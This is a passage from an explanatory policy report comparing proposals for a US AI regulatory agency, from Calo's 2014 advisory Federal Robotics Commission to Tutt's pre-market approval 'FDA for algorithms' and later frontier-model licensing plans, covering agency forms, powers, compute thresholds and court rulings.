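# Proposals for a dedicated AI agency, from robot law to frontier licensing

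## What a dedicated AI agency is, and the proposals compared here

A dedicated AI agency is a public body whose main job is to oversee artificial intelligence. Congress has not created one. Existing American regulators deal with AI within their own fields. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices that contain it, the Department of Transportation oversees self-driving cars, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau monitors the models that lenders use. Since 2014, scholars, legislators and company executives have proposed a new body to oversee the technology itself. The early proposals dealt with robots, later ones dealt with algorithms that screen job applicants or recognise faces, and most since 2023 have dealt with the few most capable AI models.

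A common reply to proposals for a new agency is that existing regulators should learn more about AI. O'Brien (2022), in *Do We Need a New Digital Regulatory Agency in the U.S.?*, argued against a new agency and called for greater technical literacy in existing ones. *Rationales, Mechanisms, and Challenges to Regulating AI*, a guide by members of the National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC), which advises the White House, treats the choice as a matter of expertise. Existing agencies know more about medicine, housing or credit than a new one would, while the new one would be expected to know more about AI. Anyone who proposes a new agency therefore has to explain how it would share the work with existing ones.

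### How Congress creates an agency

The Constitution does not set up administrative agencies or specify how to create them. Congress creates them by ordinary law. Lawyers call such a law an "organic statute", which sets out the agency's purpose and structure, according to Tech Policy Lab's *What Is Administrative Law*. Congress can also list the agency's powers and duties in the statute and later shorten that list, according to *Congress's Authority to Influence and Control Executive Branch Agencies* (2018), a report by the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of Congress.

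An agency may issue binding rules only where Congress has given it that power, and courts have become stricter about its limits. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authority from Congress to decide a question of vast economic and political significance. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), it ended the forty-year-old practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. *Establishing a Regulatory Perimeter*, from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, therefore recommends that Congress expressly authorise an AI agency to interpret unclear terms. Even then, a court could find that Congress had delegated too much power. The difficulty is greater for AI than for most subjects, because precise wording quickly becomes outdated and vague wording invites lawsuits.

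Congress also controls agencies through their funding. Agencies get only the money Congress gives them, according to LSU Law Center's *Congressional Supervision*, and Congress can set the amount for a single programme. It can also let an agency charge the companies it regulates. The AI Now Institute cites a 2022 estimate that such fees fund 65 percent of the FDA's work. The FDA negotiates the fees with industry every five years and reports back on how it spent them, which AI Now considers a weakness. This is one route to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to favour the interests of the firms it regulates.

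### Four forms of agency

The philosopher John Danaher notes on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies that regulatory agencies differ a great deal because legislatures design them more or less from scratch. Proposals for an AI agency have mostly used four designs.

An independent commission has several members at its head instead of one. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, is the standard example. Congress usually staggers the members' terms and limits one party to a bare majority of the seats. The Congressional Research Service's *Administrative Law Primer* (2014) lists other marks of independence, including freedom from White House review of draft rules. For ninety years, the best-known protection was that a president could dismiss a commissioner only for cause, such as neglect of duty.

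The Supreme Court ended that protection on 29 June 2026, when it ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may remove FTC commissioners at will, overruling a 1935 precedent. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) considers it likely that the president can now also remove members of dozens of similar bodies at will, though the Court upheld the protection of the Federal Reserve's governors the same day. Congress can still require a quorum, or a supermajority vote that forces the president's party to win over a member from the other side, but either rule would slow the commission down. The Court tied its ruling to executive power, such as issuing binding rules, judging cases and suing in federal court. A commission that only gave advice might therefore keep the old protection, but one with power over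 AI companies probably could not. This matters for every older proposal that assumed a politically independent regulator.

A cabinet department has a single secretary, whom the president nominates, the Senate confirms and the president can dismiss. It is the highest-ranking kind of agency and the one most closely tied to the White House, which reviews its important rules before they take effect.

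Congress can also place an office inside an existing department. The Federal Aviation Administration is part of the Department of Transportation, for example, and the Federal Bureau of Investigation is part of the Department of Justice. Such an office still counts as an agency under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies make rules. It can borrow the department's lawyers, staff and laboratories from the first day, but its head answers to a secretary who has other priorities.

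The remaining form is a private body under public supervision, known as a self-regulatory organisation. Brokerage firms fund the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which makes and enforces rules for them under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* explains that public representatives must outnumber industry representatives on FINRA's board, but that worries about conflicts of interest persist. Although such a body is not strictly a public agency, it belongs in the comparison because its supporters propose it for the same job.

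### What an agency can do, from advice to permits

An agency's form is a poor guide to what it can make a company do. A cabinet department might only fund research, while a small office might be able to veto new products. The powers in the AI proposals range roughly from weak to strong.

Advice is the weakest power an agency can have. People don't have to follow the federal dietary guidelines, for example. The closest equivalent in AI is the National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk management framework, which companies may follow or ignore.

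Another power is accident investigation. The National Transportation Safety Board sends investigators to air crashes, determines the probable cause and recommends changes. It cannot fine an airline or write a safety rule. Its findings are influential because they are public and the board has no rules of its own to defend. The board has already examined crashes of self-driving cars. This power can be used only after something has gone wrong.

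Under a registration rule, a company has to tell the government that it exists and what it makes. Drug manufacturers register with the FDA this way. Registration gives officials a list of companies to inspect, but it is not a form of permission. NAIAC describes a version for AI in which developers would report details of their largest training runs, the long computations that produce a model.

Certification is an official finding that a product meets a standard. It can be voluntary. A farmer can sell tomatoes without organic certification from an inspector accredited by the Department of Agriculture, but generally can't label them organic. An agency with this power influences companies through the benefits of certification, such as a higher price or, in some AI proposals, protection from lawsuits.

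Pre-market approval is a rule that a company may not sell a product until an agency has judged it safe. The best-known example is new drugs, which manufacturers must prove safe to the FDA before selling them. The AI Now Institute attributes the FDA's strength to its control of the only route to market, and observes that no comparable control exists for AI.

A permit for the activity itself is required earlier than approval for sale. A drug company may make a new compound in its laboratory long before the FDA approves it for sale, but nobody may build a nuclear power reactor in the United States without permission from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, because the danger comes from the plant itself. For AI, the equivalent would be a permit to train a model, which a company would need before it knew exactly what the model could do.

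Writers on AI often use "licence" for both of these stronger powers. A licence is official permission, which an agency can withdraw, to develop or release a system. The 2023 proposal by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, which AI Now Institute quotes in its survey of calls for an "FDA for AI", includes a licence to deploy an advanced model widely and potentially another to develop it. The difference matters in practice because a company that fails a test before release still has the model, which may already be dangerous if stolen or used internally.

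Most real regulators combine several of these powers and enforce them by inspecting premises, subpoenaing documents, ordering recalls and imposing fines. The FDA can also bar a researcher who falsifies clinical records from the drug business, temporarily or permanently. A ban is stricter than any permit requirement because no one can apply for permission. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar, 2026) combines a ban with a new cabinet-level agency to enforce it.

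### Robots, algorithms and frontier models

The proposals also differ in what they would regulate, and their vocabulary has changed with the technology. Robot law is the legal scholarship of the 2010s on machines that sense, decide and act in the physical world. The law professor Ryan Calo defined robots in much this way in Brookings' *The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission* (2014). Scholars in this field asked, for example, who should pay when a machine injures someone by doing something neither its maker nor its owner could have foreseen.

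Tutt (2017), in *An FDA for Algorithms*, focused instead on algorithms, which are procedures for solving problems. Tutt argued that new regulation was needed because algorithms had begun to learn from data instead of following instructions written out by a programmer. On that view, a program that makes medical diagnoses needs oversight whether or not it has a body.

Algorithmic accountability is the movement to make those who use automated decisions answer for error, bias and secrecy. Typical cases are a face recognition system that misidentifies members of one group more often than others, or hiring software that applicants cannot question. New York City's requirement that employers have such hiring tools audited for bias comes from this thinking. The harm depends on where and how people use a system, and even a small, simple program can do a lot of harm.

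A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time, so a frontier model of 2023 is an ordinary one by the end of 2026. Lawmakers who want to regulate frontier models need a test that a company can apply before it finishes building one. Many have chosen a compute threshold, an amount of calculation used in training above which a rule applies.

The most widely cited figure is 10^26 operations. A company training a model on 25,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would run 2.5 × 10^19 operations a second and reach that figure in about 46 days. In a real training run, chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another. At a third of that speed, the run would take about four and a half months. The figure counts total operations, regardless of speed, and a company with more chips reaches it sooner.

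President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 used this number to decide which developers had to report to the government; President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The main attraction of a compute threshold is that companies can estimate their compute in advance and officials can check it. The AI Now Institute objected that the threshold was just above the largest model then in use, so the rule covered no existing system, and that a system's risk depends closely on its setting. The objection is fair for harms such as biased hiring, but weaker for the worry that a model might help someone build a weapon, since that danger grows with general ability, for which compute is a rough stand-in. A fixed threshold also becomes outdated as developers learn to get more ability from the same amount of compute. Some legislators consider the company as well as the model. Under the FRONTIER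 Act, a House bill of July 2026, duties would vary with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

### The ten proposals

Several of the ten entries below group together bills or plans that share a design. The last column gives the strongest power in each.

| Date | Proposal | Proposed by | Form | Strongest power |
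|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Federal Robotics Commission | Ryan Calo | Small new federal agency | Advice |
| 2016–2017 | An "FDA for algorithms" | Andrew Tutt | New federal agency | Pre-market approval |
| 2016 | Certification agency backed by liability rules | Matthew Scherer, a lawyer | New agency | Optional certification |
| 2017 | European agency for robotics and AI | European Parliament | European Union agency | Advice, possibly registration |
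| 2020 | Federal office for facial recognition | Computer scientists | New federal office | Approval according to risk |
| 2023 | Licences for frontier models | Sam Altman of OpenAI; policy researchers | New federal agency | Licence to release, perhaps to develop |
| 2024–2026 | California's Frontier Model Division; New York's AI office | State legislators | Offices inside state government | Compulsory reports |
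| 2024–2026 | Oversight inside existing federal departments | Members of Congress | Office or programme in a department | Compulsory testing and audits |
| 2026 | Industry-funded regulator on the FINRA model | Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind; Trump administration officials | Supervised private body | Testing before release |
| 2024 and 2026 | Permits and a Department of Artificial Intelligence | Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group; Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar | New federal administration; cabinet department | Permit to develop; in 2026, also a ban |

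The proposals differ greatly, so this report compares them on the same six points: what prompted the proposal, what the agency would regulate, what it could do before a release, who supported the proposal, who opposed it, and what happened to it.

The event or worry behind a proposal matters because a remedy for one harm can get in the way of addressing another. NAIAC gives the example of a tax on computing, which would suit a legislator worried about energy use but hinder researchers who need computing power to find the errors in an AI system. Deciding what the agency would regulate is often harder than it looks. AI Now Institute points out that if every company that builds AI for its own use is in the AI business, then Walmart is an AI company. The power to act before a release lets an agency prevent harm instead of only responding to it, and companies tend to fight hardest over that power.

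Classifying companies as backers or objectors takes some care, since a company may support regulation in general but oppose a particular bill, or welcome a licence that its smaller rivals could not afford. A vote in Congress is only one measure of a proposal's outcome. Most of these plans never reached a vote, and several reappeared later under another name, with a different sponsor or without their strongest power.

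## The Federal Robotics Commission, 2014

The oldest of the ten proposals is the Federal Robotics Commission, a small expert body that would have advised the rest of the American government about robots. Ryan Calo, then an assistant professor of law at the University of Washington, described it in a September 2014 paper for Brookings, a research institute in Washington, D.C. He called it a thought experiment. The paper begins with a case in which the Department of Transportation could not answer a question about a car.

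Toyota drivers had complained that their cars accelerated without warning, causing deaths and injuries. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the Department of Transportation's car safety agency, found that floor mats could trap the accelerator pedal, but other experts suspected the software. Congress told the department to look for an electronic cause. NHTSA lacked the expertise to work out how the car's software and hardware affected each other, so it asked NASA for help. In February 2011 NASA reported that it had found no electronic cause.

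Calo thought the department could not keep relying on NASA. NASA's engineers could examine an occasional case like Toyota's, but driverless cars would run far more complex software than a 2010 sedan. Borrowing experts did get the department its answer in the Toyota case, so Calo's argument depends on robots becoming so common that officials would need this kind of help routinely.

The paper makes two arguments for a commission. The first is that the officials who deal with robots know little about them and learn slowly. The second is that agencies, states and courts each deal with one kind of robot and don't share what they learn. Drones rarely came up in discussions of driverless cars, for example, although both raise questions of safety, privacy and public unease. Hiring engineers into every agency would supply the missing expertise but leave the agencies as separate as before.

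### What robots have in common

A robotics commission makes sense only if robots form a single subject for regulation. Calo argued that they do, because they share three features that existing law handles badly.

Embodiment means that a robot acts on the physical world. In Calo's phrase, robots are "software that can touch you". American law treats physical harm differently from other kinds. If a word processor freezes and destroys a document, the owner generally can't sue the software company, because the economic loss doctrine bars most claims for purely financial loss. The doctrine does not protect a company whose software breaks someone's leg. Federal law also protects online platforms from liability for much of what their users post, but Calo doubted that this protection would cover a shop selling a drone app that injured someone.

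Emergent behaviour is useful behaviour that a system's operators could not have anticipated. Amazon bought the warehouse robotics company Kiva Systems because its robots organised a warehouse in ways a person would not. But criminal and injury law usually depend on whether someone intended the harm or could have foreseen it. The artist Darius Kazemi wrote a program that buys random things on Amazon. If it bought something illegal where Kazemi lives, prosecutors would struggle to prove the intent that many statutes require. Calo feared a growing number of "victims without perpetrators". People might then use risky robots too freely because nobody would hold them responsible, or avoid useful ones for fear of unlimited liability.

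Social meaning is the tendency of people to react to robots as though they were people. Soldiers have reportedly risked their lives to save a military robot. Calo expected this tendency to cause trouble for a legal system that divides the world into people and things.

### Where officials went wrong

The clearest mistake the paper describes is in Nevada's 2011 law on driverless cars, the first passed by any state. The law defined an autonomous vehicle as one in which artificial intelligence replaces a human operator in any respect. That definition covered ordinary cars that brake by themselves to avoid a crash, so the state had to repeal it and write another.

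In 2014 Calo blamed the problems with Nevada's driverless car law on a lack of expertise, but he gave a different account to Hendrix (2025), in *Ryan Calo Wants to Change the Relationship Between Law and Technology*. In that account, Google asked Nevada for a law to permit its car, which did all the driving, and legislators based their definition on that car. Makers of luxury cars then discovered that features such as self-parking would require a special licence plate and a large bond. The 2014 paper also mentions Google's lobbying in Nevada, but as evidence that innovative companies sometimes want regulation. Together, the two accounts suggest that Nevada relied too heavily on one company to understand the technology. A commission would have helped with that only if its experts were independent of the industry, and Calo hoped to recruit people who would otherwise have worked in industry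 or universities.

Drones illustrate social meaning. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) at first tried to stay out of the surveillance debate, saying its expertise was in safety, not civil liberties. It took up privacy only after heavy outside pressure. Calo thought the agency had missed how people would feel about a flying camera, which is much easier to picture than a company collecting data online. Drone laws also tended to cover only aircraft, so the police could still use a camera robot that climbs walls, for example.

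Calo drew his examples of emergent behaviour from finance. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had spent years studying high-speed trading algorithms, which contributed to the "flash crash" of 2010, when the stock market lost a large share of its value within minutes. Calo also imagined a learning program that combined harmless pieces of data into what the law would otherwise treat as inside information. Its users might profit without knowing how it worked, and prosecutors might have no case, because the SEC's rules require a trader to be aware of the secret information.

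Cognitive radio is a less familiar example. Most radios operate on a fixed frequency so that they don't interfere with one another. A cognitive radio can select its frequency and power, and might use an emergency channel while nobody else is using it. That would let more devices share the airwaves, but a malfunction could drown out an ambulance crew's transmissions, and a hacker could make a radio in San Francisco operate as if it were in the mountains of Colorado. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had been considering the technology for ten years.

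Calo did not conclude that agencies are simply too slow. Some critics thought the FDA had approved robotic surgery too quickly by comparing it with keyhole surgery. If a surgical robot malfunctions, the surgeons have to finish by hand, which keeps the patient under anaesthetic longer.

Better advice would have helped in some of these cases more than in others. An engineer who read Nevada's bill would probably have caught the faulty definition. At the FCC, a neutral expert could have checked claims by established licence holders and the Navy that the risk of interference was too high. The insider-trading problem lies in the wording of the rules, which an adviser can criticise but only Congress or the SEC can change. The FAA neglected privacy partly because of how it saw its own job, and advice about robots would not have changed that.

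### An adviser without rules

The commission would have started with a handful of engineers and computer scientists, working beside experts in law and policy. Calo conceded in Nextgov's *US Needs a New Robotics Agency or the Machine Overlords Will Win* (2014) that it would be small by the standards of federal agencies. Its work would have been to:

- direct federal money into basic robotics research
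- attract skilled technologists who might otherwise avoid government work
- advise other agencies, such as the Department of Transportation on driverless cars, the SEC on trading algorithms and the FDA on medical robots
- advise federal, state and local lawmakers
- bring together companies, officials, academics and non-profit groups from the United States and abroad
- file briefs in court cases that turn on complicated software and hardware

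Nothing on this list would have let the commission stop a product, inspect a factory or fine a company. Calo wrote that the commission would not make rules for the use of robots, "at least not in any initial incarnation", and considered general enforcement highly undesirable while the industry was so young. The power to fund research goes beyond advice, but it gives an agency no control over a company that doesn't want the money.

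Calo argued that Congress had often created agencies in response to a technology. Radio led in the 1920s to the Federal Radio Commission, which became the FCC. Calo attributed the Federal Railroad Administration to trains, the FAA to flight, and the growth of a small hospital service into the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) to vaccines. In a shorter version of the argument on the website of Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society, Calo wrote that not having a robotics agency would go against precedent.

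Calo's precedents only partly support his proposal. The Federal Radio Commission licensed stations from the beginning and the FAA writes binding safety rules, but Calo said he did not want Congress to create a regulator. The Federal Railroad Administration dates only from 1966, long after trains arrived. For most of the time before that, Congress regulated railways through a commission for interstate commerce in general. The CDC is the closest match because it mostly studies and advises.

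### Calo's answers to sceptics

Calo reported that people usually reacted to the idea with disbelief that anyone wanted another federal agency. Calo agreed that agencies can be inefficient and prone to regulatory capture, but replied that these complaints apply to agencies in general and have little to do with robots. That is fair, but it doesn't show that a new agency would avoid these faults or that its benefits would outweigh them.

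Other sceptics thought it too early to regulate robots. Calo largely agreed. He had previously argued that makers of open robots, which users can adapt, should not be liable for what users do with them. He intended the commission to help remove obstacles to the industry as well as to warn of dangers.

A harder objection is that the government already had advisers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) worked on technical standards, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) had employed the roboticist Vijay Kumar, and the Congressional Research Service briefed legislators. Calo conceded that such bodies could do the job in theory. But each had a narrow subject or served one audience, and it would be awkward for one of them to start advising everybody. Calo also thought that scattered expertise would make less sense as robots became more important. In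 Stanford CIS's *The United States Needs a Federal Robotics Agency Before It's Too Late*, he dismissed two smaller remedies, a robotics expert in each agency and a network of outside advisers, as inefficient. The awkwardness of expanding an existing body's role seems a weak reason to create an agency, since Congress can widen that body's mandate. The growing importance of robots is a better reason, but it leaves open what the commission would grow into.

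The writer Cory Doctorow could think of no legal principle that would apply to robots and not be equally useful for computers. Calo answered that robots have bodies, and that the law treats physical injury differently. This answer suits cars and drones but not trading algorithms, which Calo could include only by counting systems that act on the world "physically, or at least directly". He added that even if robots are just computers, few people in government understand computers that act without human intervention. This second argument holds up better, but it supports expertise in software generally. Later writers took it in that direction. *Smart Policies for Artificial Intelligence* (2016) endorsed something like Calo's commission but suggested calling it the Federal AI and Robotics Commission, and Tutt, who drew on Calo's work, proposed an agency for algorithms.

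### From adviser to regulator

The most persistent objection came from *Do We Really Need a Federal Robotics Commission?*, a reply in the libertarian magazine *Reason*. It accepted that Calo wanted only an advisory body but predicted that the commissioners would seek larger budgets and more power. It warned that they might eventually hold back robots and AI, as it said the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had held back nuclear power.

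The comparison with nuclear power is poor because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did not start as an advisory body. When Congress created it in 1974, it took over the power to license reactors from the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated the industry. Advisory bodies can also remain advisory for a long time, as the National Transportation Safety Board has since 1967. The Office of Technology Assessment advised Congress on new technology for about twenty years without becoming a regulator, and Congress closed it in 1995. Only a new law could have turned the Federal Robotics Commission into a regulator, however ambitious its members were.

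Even so, Calo's own words give the objection some support. He preferred a new body to NIST or the White House office partly because it could "eventually coordinate and regulate the technology in earnest". A reader who fears a robot regulator can reasonably object to a body designed so that it could become one. Calo could have avoided this objection by recommending a permanently advisory body, such as the revived Office of Technology Assessment that a footnote in the paper mentions.

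An adviser can also gain influence without a change in the law. In Stanford CIS's *Robotics experts tell Congress the U.S. is in danger*, Calo repeated that it was too early to write rules, but wanted officials to have expert help when companies ask them to "sign off on new technologies". According to the article, the commission could review computer systems to check that they complied with the law. If the FAA refused to approve any drone the commission had doubts about, the commission would have something close to a veto, though the FAA could still ignore its advice.

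Public accounts of the proposal soon blurred the distinction between advising and regulating. Calo's New York Times article appeared on the robotics website Robohub as *A new regulatory agency for autonomous technology is needed first* (2015), and the research institute Brookings titled its own summary of the paper *The need for a new agency to regulate robots*. Editors often choose headlines, so these are weak evidence of Calo's intentions, but they show how easily the public could take a proposal for an advisory agency as a call for regulation.

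### The bodies that already existed

Roboticists raised a different complaint. In Robohub's *When it comes to regulating robotics, multiple questions are at issue* (2014), Frank Tobe, publisher of the trade publication The Robot Report, noted that Calo had left out the National Robotics Initiative, two congressional groups on robots and unmanned vehicles, the White House office's coordination work and the US Roadmap for Robotics. Tobe thought that proceeding without them would waste an opportunity for the whole field.

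The omission matters most for research funding. The National Science Foundation and other agencies, including NASA and the Departments of Defense and Agriculture, launched the National Robotics Initiative in September 2011. *Next Generation Robotics* (2016) gives its goal as speeding up the development and use of robots that work beside people, and its grants also covered research on the robots' social and economic effects. The commission's first task would therefore have duplicated a programme that was already three years old. But the initiative did not advise the FAA on drones or help Nevada write a definition, so it did not cover most of the commission's other proposed work. Tobe's complaint about the White House office is only partly right, because Calo did discuss it as an alternative. Calo later took up one of the missing pieces by helping to edit a new edition of the roadmap.

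Tobe added that nobody can regulate something without defining it, and that the experts presenting research alongside Calo's had not agreed on what a robot is. Calo did offer a definition, but Nevada's experience shows how much can go wrong in turning a scholar's definition into one that works in law. A vague boundary is less of a problem for an advisory body than for a regulator, because nobody is fined for being on the wrong side of it.

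Andra Keay, who runs the industry group Silicon Valley Robotics, was more sympathetic. In Robohub's *A call for debate on robot policy* (2014), Keay argued that one central agency would not be enough, since robots would enter almost every field and several regulators would always have a say. Keay still recommended a US Robotics Commission while the technology was new, perhaps as a division of NASA. This is compatible with Calo's plan, which left the FAA, the FDA and other regulators in charge of their own fields. The disagreement was mainly about whether the advisory body should be a separate agency.

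### What happened to the idea

Congress did not create the commission, and agencies have continued to make robot policy within their own fields. On 28 July 2026 the FCC added foreign-made advanced robots, including humanoid and four-legged ones, to its Covered List, which prevents new models from getting the approval they need for sale in the United States. *Securing the Robotics Supply Chain* (Bethel, 2026) considered the security concern substantive but warned that American robotics researchers already depend on the supply chains the decision restricts. Calo's argument from piecemeal treatment fits this case well, because a communications regulator made a decision with large effects on robotics research, which is outside its field. A commission could have warned the FCC about those effects but could not have stopped the decision.

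Calo still argues that the government lacks expertise, but he has not asked for a new AI regulator in his main public statements on AI since 2023. In *Prepared Written Testimony and Statement for the Record* (2024), he urged the Senate Commerce Committee to pass a privacy law, re-establish the Office of Technology Assessment and fund NIST properly. NIST now houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a later advisory body. When a senator asked about AI-enabled scams, Calo recommended investing in the Federal Trade Commission and its expertise (Senate Commerce Committee, *The Need to Protect Americans' Privacy and the AI Accelerant*, official record, 2025).

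At the same hearing Senator Peter Welch made an argument much like Calo's from 2014. Welch wanted a commission for digital platforms whose responsibilities would include AI, and cited the SEC and the aviation regulator as precedents. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute replied that agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission already had the technical expertise and needed more money. Morgan Reed, who represented small software companies, said it would be very hard to staff a whole new agency while the technology was changing so fast. Reed's point applies less to the small office Calo had imagined than to a full regulator.

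In 2014 Calo used Nevada as an example of what happens when a state legislates without expert help. In his 2024 testimony he called it unrealistic and wasteful to make technology companies comply with a patchwork of state privacy laws. But in UW News' *Ryan Calo, law professor and interdisciplinary researcher, talks about his new book* (2026), he defended the states as laboratories for AI law and criticised federal attempts to override them. These positions can be reconciled, because in 2024 he was asking Congress to pass a strong national law, whereas in 2026 federal leaders wanted to remove state laws when there was almost no federal regulation to replace them. He also called for protection for whistleblowers, better access to data for independent researchers and "truly top-notch expertise within government".

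## An FDA for algorithms, 2016–2017

Calo's commission could only have advised. The lawyer Andrew Tutt next proposed an agency that could keep a product off the market, as the FDA does with drugs. Tutt worked at the Department of Justice but wrote in a personal capacity. He presented the idea at a Yale Law School conference in 2016 and published it in a law journal the next year. The agency would have left most algorithms alone and required approval only for certain complex and dangerous ones. To get approval, their makers would have had to show that the product was safe and effective for its intended use and that they had guarded against harmful misuse.

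### Why algorithms and not robots

Tutt took much from Calo but disagreed, in a footnote, about what to regulate. Many scholars writing about robots seemed to Tutt to be describing the problems of complex algorithms. Regulating algorithms removes the difficulty Calo had with stock-trading software, but every computer program is an algorithm, so the agency would need a way to choose which ones to regulate.

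Tutt was most concerned with algorithms that learn, and compared two chess programs to show how they differ from hand-programmed ones. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, judged positions by more than 8,000 features, most of which its programmers had chosen and weighted by hand. Giraffe, a program from 2015, worked out its own features. After 72 hours of training, it could evaluate positions about as well as programs that experts had tuned for decades. A programmer can trace a bad move by Deep Blue to a particular setting, but nobody wrote Giraffe's settings. Tutt therefore expected learned systems to be hard to predict before they fail and hard to explain afterwards.

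One example was an answer by IBM's Watson, which beat two human champions on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. The category was "U.S. Cities", and the clue asked for a city whose largest airport is named for a Second World War hero and whose second largest is named for a battle. Both humans wrote Chicago, but Watson answered Toronto. Its engineers suggested this might have happened because the program gave little weight to category names, because some American towns are called Toronto, or because the Canadian city has a team in baseball's American League. They did not know which was right and had no ready way to prevent a similar mistake. They did notice that Watson had given the answer a very low confidence score. That weakens the example a little, since an operator could have a person check any answer below a certain score.

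The other example was a fatal crash in 2016, when a Tesla using Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, failed to brake for a truck turning across its path. The radar and cameras might have missed the truck, the software might have mistaken it for an overhead sign, or the brakes might have failed. Tutt admitted that the algorithm might not have been at fault. In 2017 the National Transportation Safety Board blamed the truck driver for failing to give way and the car's driver for relying too much on Autopilot, which Tesla had let drivers use on roads it was not designed for. The crash is therefore better evidence for limiting where people use such software than for the claim that nobody can explain its failures.

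Tutt doubted that lawsuits could deal with such cases. If a hiring program rejects too many women, the cause might be a programmer's error, training data that reflect past discrimination, or chance. A court would struggle to decide who was responsible if one company wrote the code, another supplied the data, and an employee confirmed each decision.

### Standards, disclosure and approval

The agency's mildest role would have been to set standards, beginning with a way to sort algorithms by complexity. Tutt sketched five types:

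| Type | Nickname | Description |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | White box | Follows fixed instructions |
| 1 | Grey box | Does not always give the same result, but people can easily predict and explain it |
| 2 | Black box | Has emergent properties that people find difficult or impossible to predict or explain |
| 3 | Sentient | Can pass a Turing test, which Tutt equates with reaching human intelligence |
| 4 | Singularity | Can repeatedly improve itself |

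Types 0 to 2 on the scale depend on how well people understand the algorithm, while types 3 and 4 depend on its abilities. Neither measures danger. A film recommender may be a black box, while a program that follows fixed instructions to control a radiotherapy machine can kill a patient. Tutt wanted the agency to consider potential harm as well, but did not work out how to combine it with the scale.

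Performance standards would set how well an algorithm must work. For a self-driving car, Tutt suggested a standard of fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents and 80 injuries per 100 million miles, shown with 95 percent confidence. He based those figures on American roads in 2012. A trading program would have to predict how much its returns would vary, and its owner would have to tell investors. A hiring program would have to meet the "80 percent rule" in existing federal guidelines. Under that rule, if 50 of every 100 men pass, at least 40 of every 100 women should.

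Design standards could encourage companies to build software that people can explain. Programmers might, for example, find out which hidden features make a black box work and build a more transparent program that performs equally well. Liability standards would divide responsibility for harm among those who write, sell, install and use an algorithm. Tutt left the division to the agency, which he said should work it out with companies, open-source programmers, customers and potential victims.

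The agency's next role would have been to require disclosure. Tutt borrowed a scheme from the law professor Frank Pasquale, in which rules vary in how much a company must reveal, to whom and how soon. Under light rules, an outside organisation would certify the code or training data and keep them secret. A company might instead have to publish a plain account of how its algorithm works and what errors to expect, much as it tells investors about business risks. Under strict rules, the agency could make it publish technical details even where state law protects them as trade secrets.

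The agency's strongest power would have been to require approval before sale. A company would agree on studies with the agency and use them to prove that its product met the standard. The agency could also attach conditions, such as approving a cruise-control program only for highways. Selling an unapproved algorithm, or using an approved one for an unapproved purpose, could lead to legal penalties. The penalties for unapproved uses would make the proposal stricter than American drug law, which lets doctors prescribe an approved drug for an unapproved use, although the FDA restricts how the manufacturer can promote that use.

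### Why a single federal agency

Tutt argued against leaving the matter to the states, although their courts had adapted accident law to the car. Software easily crosses state lines, and fifty sets of rules would burden companies without necessarily protecting anyone. State judges would also adapt slowly, and industries can capture state legislatures as well as federal agencies. A federal agency could offer companies preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, which Tutt expected them to want.

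A more serious alternative was to leave algorithms to existing federal agencies. Tutt objected that separate agencies might regulate the same algorithm in conflicting ways and fail to learn from one another. One learning algorithm might someday both drive cars and fly aircraft, he argued, and Watson could advise both doctors and investors.

Tutt also borrowed an argument from Oren Bar-Gill and Elizabeth Warren, whose work argued for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. They said bank regulators had the power to protect borrowers but little motivation, because their main job was to keep banks profitable, while the Federal Trade Commission had the motivation but too little power. The parallel is weak for cars, because the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration exists to make roads safer. It lacked the power to approve cars before sale, and Tutt noted reports that it might ask Congress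 for that power. If Congress had granted it, the agency could have achieved much of what Tutt wanted for driving software without a new regulator.

The article is also unclear about how the new agency would share work with existing ones. At one point Tutt suggests that it would be useful even if other agencies kept primary responsibility for their own technologies. Later he gives it "ultimate authority over algorithmic safety", whatever product contains the algorithm, which means it could overrule the FDA on a medical device.

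Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson argued against a central regulator in the Federalist Society's *The Problem with AI Licensing an FDA for Algorithms*, published after a Senate hearing on AI in May 2023. They accepted that technical knowledge of AI is much the same in every field, but repeated the familiar argument that existing agencies know more about its particular uses. They thought an agency covering every use would end up regulating the whole economy, and feared that leading companies would help write the rules in ways that raised their rivals' costs. Their distinction between technical and policy knowledge only partly answers Tutt's argument about conflicting rules. A shared technical office could help every agency, but someone would still have to settle disagreements between them.

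Tutt preferred a single director whom the president could not dismiss at will. A federal appeals court ruled against that design in 2016, as Tutt acknowledged, and the Supreme Court ruled it out in 2020. Tutt's fallback was an independent commission, but its members would probably also lack protection from dismissal under the Court's 2026 ruling on the Federal Trade Commission.

### Driving software and a chatbot

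The proposal works best for a product like driving software, which has one intended use, failures that are easy to count, and human drivers as a standard of comparison. The agency would probably class it as a black box, require accident figures and perhaps approve it first for highways.

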